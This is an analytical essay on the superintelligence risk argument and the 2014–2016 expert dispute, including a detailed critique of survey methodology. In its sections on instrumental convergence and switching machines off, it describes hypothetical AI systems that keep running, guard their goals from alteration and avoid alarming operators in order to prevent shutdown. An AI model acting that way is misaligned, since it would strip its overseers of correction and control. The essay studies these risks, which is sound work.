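# How AI researchers received the superintelligence risk argument, and the 2016 dispute over what experts believe

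## Bostrom's argument and what experts can be asked about it

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. He argued that machines may one day far exceed human abilities, and that this would probably be catastrophic for humanity unless their makers took great care. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and AI researchers publicly disagreed about it for the next few years. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, presented a one-question poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that Etzioni had asked about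 the timing of superintelligence, not its danger. To judge between them, readers need to know what Bostrom argued and which questions about it an expert can answer.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creative work in science. The definition applies whatever the intellect runs on and whether or not it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do much that no single person can, they perform far worse than one brain at other tasks, such as holding a conversation. Superintelligence is therefore well above human level, so a forecast for human-level AI is not a forecast for superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of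 a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom had worked out the core of his case before the book. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. A highly intelligent machine could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so on its own it gives no reason to expect a harmful goal. Bostrom gave a practical reason, which is that a simple goal like counting sand is easier to build into a machine than anything like the full set of human values.

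An objective that a designer writes down may therefore leave out something people care about. Russell, who wrote the field's best-known textbook with Peter Norvig, focused on this problem in his short statement of the argument, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted as a description of its position. *Of myths and moonshine* considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if one of those matters to people, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

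Neglected variables can move because they compete for resources with the variables being optimised. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between irrigation, *x*, and the flow left in the river, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Its designers set it to maximise the harvest, which is 10√*x* tonnes, and left the river out of the objective. More irrigation always increases the harvest, so the program chooses *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, which produces 100 tonnes of crops and a dry riverbed. The last unit of water adds only about half a tonne, but the objective counts no loss from taking it out of the river. If people in fact value the river as much as the crops, say at 10√*x* + 10√*y* in total, they would prefer an even split, which scores 141.4, compared with 100 for the program's plan.

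With weaker pumps, which can divert at most 60 units, the program's plan scores 140.7, almost the best possible, and its designers would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Better pumps increase the harvest but lower the total. A fault in the objective can therefore stay hidden in a less capable system and appear in a more capable one. The effect depends on the crops and the river drawing on the same water. If leaving a neglected thing alone does not reduce the objective, an optimiser gains nothing by disturbing it, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". Writing again for the online forum Edge, he made the general point: "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

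Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A machine with a bad objective would therefore probably not stay passive in other respects, which makes the bad objective matter more. A system with a goal for next year's harvest, for example, can do more to meet it by still running then, so a good planner has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to keep its goal unaltered, since a system with a new goal will stop working towards the old one. "Reason" here means only that an action raises the chance of meeting the objective; it implies no emotion or malice. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book in *Futures*, lists the other convergent aims that Bostrom named: better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom allowed exceptions,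 such as an agent that might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners. He was describing a tendency across a wide range of goals, and one can accept it without thinking that every capable system must behave this way.

People usually correct a machine's bad objective by stopping the machine and rewriting its program. This may fail with a system more capable than its operators, because the system has reason to prevent both steps and may see them coming. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), likened simply switching such a machine off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. The summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humans facing such a system to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because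 they make the first move. Bostrom concluded that the makers of such a system would have to work out how to control it before building it.

This last step leans heavily on speed. If machines improve slowly, with many projects at about the same level, people have time to find faults and other systems can check a faulty one. Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

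rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies much of the effort itself, its improvement may speed up and one project may get far ahead of the rest. Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise, but he thought a fast or moderate one deserved serious attention. Brundage reports a doubt from the economist Robin Hanson, who held that intelligence is a collection of many good mental tools, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for a single project to outpace the world. Brundage also reports that the researcher Katja Grace found little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. He thought the book hardly settles the matter, and that seems right, because the failure of correction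 needs more additional assumptions than the other two steps. AI researchers criticised the other steps too.

### Four questions

Someone who has followed the argument can ask an expert four different things about it:

1. When will such systems arrive?
2. Would they be dangerous?
3. How likely is a catastrophe?
4. Is work on the problem useful now?

The second and third are easy to run together. Whether superintelligent systems would be dangerous is a conditional matter: it concerns what would happen if people built them by roughly the methods they use today. The likelihood of a catastrophe takes in everything else as well, including whether anybody ever builds such a system and whether researchers find a remedy in time. In the simplest form,

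P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe, if built)

and an expert can think the danger real and the overall probability small. How small it would have to be before one could ignore it is a further matter of judgement. Russell set the bar very low. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, he wrote that nobody needs a proof of disaster, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

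Hanna and Paul are two hypothetical researchers in 2016. Hanna expects superintelligence around 2100. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that people will eventually build it and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that it will end in catastrophe. Paul expects it by 2035 and is 95 per cent sure that it will come, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent because he thinks engineers will find control easy. Hanna's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. Paul's is 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent. A pollster who asked them only for dates, and who took a late date as a sign of calm, would wrongly conclude that Paul was more worried than Hanna. These figures also don't settle the fourth question. Hanna might believe that nobody can do useful work until the design of the machines is clearer, while Paul might support a small research programme as an inexpensive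 precaution.

Bostrom separated the danger of superintelligence from the question of when it might arrive, writing in the preface that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI is close, or that anyone can say precisely when one might occur. Dafoe and Russell quoted the sentence near the start of *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review.

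Researchers had treated an answer to the first question as an answer to the fourth before. Notes of a conversation with Russell from February 2014, a few months before the argument over the book began, mention an earlier AAAI panel on the risks of AI (Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, 2014). The panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far in the future to be of present concern. That conclusion uses a date to judge usefulness and does not address danger.

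A questionnaire can ask about these matters separately. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace, Dafoe and their colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another question, they told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". This let respondents judge the outcome without predicting the date. They also asked, separately, how important respondents considered the problem Russell had described.

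### Where timing matters to Bostrom's case

Dates still matter, mainly for judging urgency. If superintelligence is *T* years away and a reliable method of control takes *S* years to develop and put into use, work must begin within *T* − *S* years. Russell gives the example of a large asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. If *T* is 50 and *S* is 40, work must begin within ten years, whereas if *T* is 300, a researcher could reasonably leave the problem to later generations. A confident forecast of several centuries would therefore be a good argument against starting work now, though it would not rebut the claim of danger. A forecast of several decades is a much weaker argument, since nobody knows that *S* is small.

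Timing also affects how much useful work anyone can do today. The further off the machines are, the less researchers know about how they will work, and the more likely it is that methods developed now will not apply to them. Later researchers will have better tools and real systems to test. This is a serious consideration, and the orthogonality thesis does not address it. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Russell granted that few AI researchers believed superintelligence to be imminent. He still argued for an early start because breakthroughs are hard to predict, professional standards and global regulation take a long time to establish, and commercial and military momentum will only grow.

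He also pointed out that even ordinary machines need some grasp of human values. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, gives the example of a household robot that cooks the cat when someone asks for a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house. Work on that kind of failure is useful whatever the timeline. But it covers only part of Bostrom's problem, because the owner of a household robot can still unplug it.

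Bostrom also relied on dates. His 1998 paper argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, so readers had some reason to associate him with early arrival. He was more guarded in the book. As Brundage quotes him, he thought it reasonable to give human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance by mid-century, with some chance of its coming much sooner or much later, and he considered the range of possible outcomes, from extremely good to human extinction, reason enough for a closer look. He drew that summary from expert opinion, so a critic who disputes the forecasts is disputing part of his grounds for giving the subject attention now.

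### Chronology, 2012 to 2017

- **May 2012:** Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will* in the journal *Minds and Machines*.
- **2012–2013:** Vincent Müller and Bostrom survey AI experts about the arrival of human-level machine intelligence and its effects.
- **2014:** Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **14 November 2014:** Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on Edge, calls the idea of a machine takeover a mythology akin to religion. Russell's genie passage is a comment on the essay.
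- **January 2015:** Russell drafts an open letter that calls for research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands go on to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).
- **By July 2015:** Musk gives $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.
- **September 2016:** Etzioni publishes his poll of AAAI Fellows.
- **November 2016:** Etzioni responds to Dafoe and Russell's reply in *MIT Technology Review*.
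- **14 December 2016:** AI Impacts publishes results from its survey of machine-learning researchers.
- **2017:** Grace and her colleagues release the paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

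## The 2012–2013 expert survey by Müller and Bostrom

While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and fellow philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts, and he used the results in the book. Etzioni attacked this survey in 2016. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) sets out the method and the full results. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of them (31 per cent) responded. How well the results represent expert opinion depends largely on who those 170 people were.

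### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom's PT-AI group consisted of people who had attended Müller's October 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. He and Bostrom wrote to all 88 more than a year later, and 43 replied. Most did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would advance easily. The AGI group came from two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. Müller and Bostrom organised one of these and hosted the other. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 of the 111 participants replied.

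The other two groups had no such connection with the organisers. EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, accepts only published researchers. The request went to its mailing list of about 250 people, and 26 replied. For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most cited authors in AI from Microsoft Academic Search and replaced those who had died; 29 replied. The ranking counted citations from all years, which favours long careers. The group was older than academics in general and included many Americans.

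Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them a single request but counted their answer in each group, so the 170 answers may come from fewer than 170 people. The home discipline was computer science for 107 respondents and philosophy for 20. Respondents rated their own expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

### What they asked

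Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have put people off or linked the survey to one school of thought. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, and defined it as a machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person does them. An opening question about promising research approaches was there mainly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve. Three further questions produced the results that people quote:

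- On dates: "By what year would you see" a 10, 50 and 90 per cent "probability for such HLMI to exist?" Respondents were to suppose that science would carry on "without major negative disruption", and they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".
- On the step to superintelligence, they were to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. How likely was it that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions"?
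- On impact, they made the same assumption. "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes.

Müller and Bostrom present the answers on impact under the heading of superintelligence, but the question mentions only HLMI. Someone who doubted that HLMI would lead to anything greater could answer it with ordinary economic troubles in mind. Several respondents had such troubles in mind, judging by the remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the conference's website. One anonymous respondent feared a society in which a few very rich owners of the technology leave the majority with little. Bill Hibbard thought the main problem was a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. The category "on balance bad" therefore covers much more than Bostrom's argument, which is closer to "extremely bad", explained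 on the form as "existential catastrophe".

Respondents also criticised the definition of HLMI. One pointed out that "most professions" is an easier target if "scientist" counts as one profession than if each kind of scientist counts separately. Another thought that a bundle of specialised programs might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have said what they meant by "most". The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers used a stricter definition.

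### The results

| | TOP100 | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 50% | 75% |
| Impact extremely good (mean) | 20% | 24% |
| Impact on balance good (mean) | 40% | 28% |
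| Impact more or less neutral (mean) | 19% | 17% |
| Impact on balance bad (mean) | 13% | 13% |
| Impact extremely bad (mean) | 8% | 18% |

The two bad outcomes total 21 per cent for TOP100 and 31 per cent overall. Some summaries of the survey contain errors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the overall dates in the row for TOP100, which hides the ten-year gap between the two groups at the 50 per cent mark. The results page on the PT-AI website lists different overall impact figures, which add up to 110 per cent.

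The impact figures are means of the probabilities that respondents gave, so the 21 per cent for TOP100 is not the share of its members who expected a bad outcome. Respondents can also disagree widely without the mean showing it. If 25 of the 29 TOP100 respondents had put existential catastrophe at 3 per cent and the other four at 39 per cent, the mean would still be 8 per cent, although nobody had given that figure.

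The dates are medians, so a few very late answers cannot distort them. But Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who ticked "never": two at the 10 per cent mark, seven at 50 per cent and 28 at 90 per cent. This makes little difference at 50 per cent but matters more at 90 per cent. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, the median of all 170 answers is about three-fifths of the way through those 142 years, ordered from earliest to latest, so the true median for a 90 per cent chance is probably later than 2075. The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. About 18 per cent of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the opening question, yet only 4 per cent said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent.

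### The weight of the two conferences

PT-AI and AGI together supplied 115 of the 170 answers, or 68 per cent. Comparing all the groups shows which overall figures depend on these two groups' large share.

| Group | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
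| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The mix of respondents affects the dates only a little. The overall median for a 50 per cent chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's. The other groups' medians are no more than ten years later, and Müller and Bostrom covered the difference by writing "2040–2050" in their summary. For a 90 per cent chance, the TOP100 median is five years earlier than the median for the whole sample.

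The figures for speed and danger are much less secure. The 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within 30 years is higher than the median of every group except AGI. On impact, the 115 conference participants gave the two bad outcomes an average of 35.6 per cent, and the 55 respondents from EETN and TOP100 gave them 20.1 per cent. The overall figure is simply these two averages weighted by numbers:

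(115 × 35.6 + 55 × 20.1) ÷ 170 ≈ 31

Weighting each group by how many people Müller and Bostrom invited, instead of how many answered, would lower the overall estimate of a bad outcome to 25 per cent. The groups differ more on existential catastrophe alone, at about 22 per cent among the conference participants and 7 per cent among the rest. The abstract's statement that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad outcome therefore fairly describes the sample but not the field's most cited researchers, whose estimate was closer to one in five.

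Enthusiasts for general AI who expect it soon and fear it may explain part of the difference. The AGI group did have unusual views about research, with 46 per cent choosing whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, as a promising approach, while nobody in TOP100 did. But the PT-AI group, which included many sceptics about AI, gave the bad outcomes almost the same probability as the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom contrasted "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) with "technical" ones, but that does not quite fit either, since they also reported that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Participants in both PT-AI and AGI were interested enough in large questions about AI to attend a conference on them, and both groups had a connection with the people running the survey.

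### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom recognized the risk of non-response bias: people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, might ignore the survey, leaving their views underrepresented. In their letter to the TOP100 group, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided" and warned that the questionnaire would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to respond. Only 29 of the 100 did, far too few by that standard. The letter also announced that the results would appear in a book with "Superintelligence" and "Dangers" in its title, which undid some of their effort to keep the questionnaire neutral.

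Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference, was among those who refused to respond. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Dreyfus had argued for decades that AI researchers misunderstood human intelligence, which he thought relies on bodily skill and a feel for context that nobody can write down as rules. The researchers had given him plenty to criticise, such as the 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, called Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years.

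His complaint about bias is partly right. Someone who thought HLMI impossible could answer "never" when asked for dates, but then had to assume it existed for the next two questions. Tom Ziemke, who did respond, also objected to this and asked whether it would make the answers very difficult to interpret. A conditional question is a good way to separate how dangerous HLMI would be from how likely it is, but respondents who consider the condition impossible have little to base an answer on. But the questionnaire did not suggest that superintelligence was imminent, since respondents could give dates almost 3,000 years away.

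Some people who shared Dreyfus's doubts still responded. J. Mark Bishop cited Dreyfus in a comment, argued that the definition of HLMI forced him to answer "never" and zero, and suspected that the sample was too optimistic. An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would achieve nothing worthwhile until researchers dealt with Dreyfus's objections. So the sample includes sceptics, but nobody knows whether it includes enough of them.

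Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether non-respondents expected later dates. They picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from PT-AI expected HLMI later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 expected it sooner than their colleagues, and their date for a 50% chance was about 25 years before the group's median. Müller and Bostrom said the sample was too small for confident conclusions, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates.

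Three answers cannot remove that worry. The other 25 people stayed silent even under pressure, and anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus is likely to be among them. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates, so the exercise gives no information about whether non-respondents saw less danger. That could matter a great deal. If the 71 silent members of TOP100 would have given the bad outcomes an average of *s* per cent, the mean for all 100 would be

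0.29 × 21 + 0.71 × *s*

which is about 10 per cent if *s* is 5 and about 27 per cent if *s* is 30. Nothing in the survey makes one of these values more likely than the other.

### Perception and prediction

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions of when HLMI would arrive. They noted that forecasts of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. They still argued that, since experts thought superintelligence likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, people should study its effects before it was too late. Their more modest argument, which is safer because it does not depend on who answered the survey, was that they knew of no compelling reason to expect that progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

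Predictions also varied a good deal with the audience and the question. Müller and Bostrom published some answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. Participants had estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41 per cent were "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent were "never". Such a simulation is harder than doing most jobs, which explains some of the difference from the 2012–2013 results, but probably not all of it.

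### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, had asked computer scientists about the danger forty years earlier. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traced it through the archives to a small meeting that Michie organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. He gave the participants the questionnaire to fill in on the first and last days, and later sent it to the 67.

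One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered, and "substantial" is vague. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. Müller and Bostrom give different percentages, but these add up to only 62 and look like numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that the forecasts were not especially optimistic, despite early AI researchers' reputation for optimism.

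In 1972, Michie asked computer scientists about danger and timing separately. Roughly three-quarters of respondents thought human-level machines were more than 20 years away, and roughly half thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible. If much the same people answered both questions, at least about a quarter of them must have held both views.

The researchers at Villa Serbelloni mostly took the long wait as a reason to do nothing yet. They listed dangers, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, but John McCarthy, who had named AI, said it was "too early to speculate". Powell doubts that the long wait was their only reason, since they also had research funding to protect. She compares them to later researchers who use surveys such as Müller and Bostrom's to justify concentrating on advanced future systems. The parallel is only partial, because Müller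 and Bostrom used their forecasts to argue for starting work. Michie wanted the discussion to continue and tried to arrange another conference for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

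## What AI researchers said in public, 2014 to 2016

Few leading AI researchers answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, but many spoke to the press after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates warned about AI in 2014 and early 2015. None of those three was an AI researcher, so journalists turned to people who were. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) questioned four and concluded that genuine researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made the same argument in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* in May 2015.

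Critics gave five main reasons for not worrying. Some deny that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, while others deny only that anyone can usefully work on the danger yet. Timing came up most often. Luke Muehlhauser, who until 2015 directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the risk, kept an index of replies to critics, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015). He labelled six of the nine replies he wrote himself as dealing at least partly with timelines. The labels come from an opponent of the critics, and a few of the critics were economists or physicists rather than AI researchers. Muehlhauser labelled the objection of Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, "Consciousness confusion? Not sure."

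### Too far off to study

The best-known remark of the period, which exists in several wordings, came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. The fullest version is from an interview with the news site Fusion, which survives on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to it on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February 2015. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that Mars might well be overcrowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and that people might be dying there, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

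Ng's later versions of the comparison were shorter and blunter. At a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". His Quora answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* applied the comparison to "AI evil superintelligence". His claim was narrower than the denial of any danger that these remarks suggest on their own, since he allowed in the interview that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He also told the 2016 audience that he did not object to committees on the subject, although he did not want to sit on one.

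He had a better reason than distance for thinking the work unproductive. He pointed out that translation programs had already processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People must therefore learn in some other way, and human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If that is right, research on the safety of existing programs may not apply to human-level AI.

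Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was more dismissive. In his Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (11 November 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". With spectacular luck, he thought, the next 30 years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". He thought people were mistaking progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. A program can learn to pick out pictures of cats without grasping that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander, and a Roomba cleans a house without any notion that houses or people exist. Brooks also didn't expect faster computers to close the gap. Winged aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and they did it mainly by working out the mathematics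 of stalling, though faster chips helped.

Brooks was surer of his dates than his evidence allowed. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' forecasts and other people's. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which must also apply to his own guess of several centuries. A few months later, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) warned that the question of when machines will reach human-level intelligence is "fraught with danger", because "intelligence" covers so many different things.

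Russell answered Brooks on Edge in November 2014 with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of extracting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell wrote that an idea can refute an expert's "impossible" within hours, whereas Brooks had suggested centuries. Readers of the forum LessWrong then passed the example around.

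The example is good evidence against confidence like Rutherford's, but weaker evidence that the wait will be short. Szilard demonstrated fission with neutrons only in March 1939, more than five years after he had the idea. One famous mistake also doesn't show how often such dismissals are right.

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, made a more modest case for starting early. Scott Alexander quotes him in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. McAllester recalled John McCarthy's estimate that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away, and thought this uncertainty made it prudent to consider the problem. But he also expected the first general AI systems to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for methods of control. That partly supports Ng, because it implies that some of the most useful work can't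 be done until those systems exist.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Etzioni set out his position in December 2014, almost two years before his poll, in an article for the online magazine Backchannel. The blog The Dragon's Tales (2014) reprinted part of it. He wrote that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will form its own goals and have a will of its own. He argued that this is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Unlike Ng's remark, this is a denial of the danger itself, and it would apply however soon the machines arrived.

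Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed. LeCun held that machines would have no "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless engineers built them in; Russell quoted the remark in 2019 without giving its date. Pinker complained in 2015 that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The most persuasive version of this view is that animals evolved a wish to survive, and in some species to dominate, because they competed to survive and reproduce. Programs have no such history, as Popular Science pointed out, so there is no obvious reason for the wish to appear in them. Brooks added that a machine trying to harm people would need a deep understanding of them to outwit them, and deep learning was not providing that either.

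Russell had already replied to this in the statement the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A machine could still come to protect itself through instrumental convergence, as a step towards a goal people had set. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, had made that argument before Bostrom's book. Alexander thought Etzioni had described the problem while trying to dismiss it, because a machine that never chooses its own goals will keep pursuing a badly written one.

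Readers debated the point when SeekingEternity (2014), in *[link] Etzioni*, posted the article to LessWrong. Kawoomba argued that a tool and an agent are almost the same program, since a general problem solver that only proposes plans becomes an agent once somebody adds a loop that carries them out. A careless instruction such as "make the trains run on time" might then be enough to cause a disaster. Another reader, chaosmage, shared the worry but thought that nobody had shown rigorously enough that general intelligence and autonomy go together, and that Etzioni was entitled to ask for a more rigorous argument. A third pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, though it did not deal with superintelligence.

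Chaosmage's judgement seems fair. Russell's reply shows that a machine can be dangerous without being ambitious or malicious, but it does not show that people will build machines that act on goals in the world. A calculator is safe because it stops after each answer. Whether engineers would keep building AI that way depended as much on what customers wanted as on the nature of intelligence.

### Switching the machine off

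Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, answered Musk and Hawking by suggesting that people would notice a takeover happening and "go about turning these computers off", according to Scientific American. This is a reasonable answer for a system that improves gradually. Such a system would depend on electricity and maintenance staff, and its first attempts to resist its operators would probably be clumsy enough to alert them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also worked on the idea of an off switch, nicknamed the "big red button".

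Russell's reply was part of the same 2014 statement, which AI Impacts summarises in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. He argued that a sufficiently capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence", so it would have a reason to avoid alarming the people who control the switch. This argument holds only for a system that already plans better than its operators, and Schmidt is probably right about weaker systems.

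Eric Horvitz, head of Microsoft Research and a former president of the AAAI, appeared in the press as a voice of restraint, and he doubted that existing programs could develop into anything that takes over the world. Yet in a radio interview that Alexander quotes, the reporter described Horvitz and his colleagues as asking how one might design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. People who deny the danger because an AI could be switched off would therefore still need some of the research that Russell wanted, to make sure that the switch works.

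### Distraction and damage to the field

Ng thought people were worrying about the wrong thing. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported his view that the worst case was widespread unemployment, not killer robots. He told Fusion that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

Lanier, a computer scientist, developed the charge of distraction furthest. He imagined a small drone that can kill a person and that anyone can print cheaply. In one version of the story, teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of these drones, and in the other an AI program does. Lanier thought the difference didn't matter, because the drones do the killing and society has to find a way to control them in both cases. In his view, talk of runaway programs let the technology industry avoid that awkward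 political problem and hid the people whose work the programs use. Translation software needs fresh examples from millions of human translators every day, but companies presented it as a freestanding intelligence and paid the translators nothing for their examples.

The drone example is convincing because the teenagers and the program do the same thing. It would not cover a program that found a means of harm nobody had thought to control, which is closer to what Bostrom feared. Lanier answered that no good enough algorithm existed and that the possibility was speculative. At that point he was arguing about timing, as Ng did.

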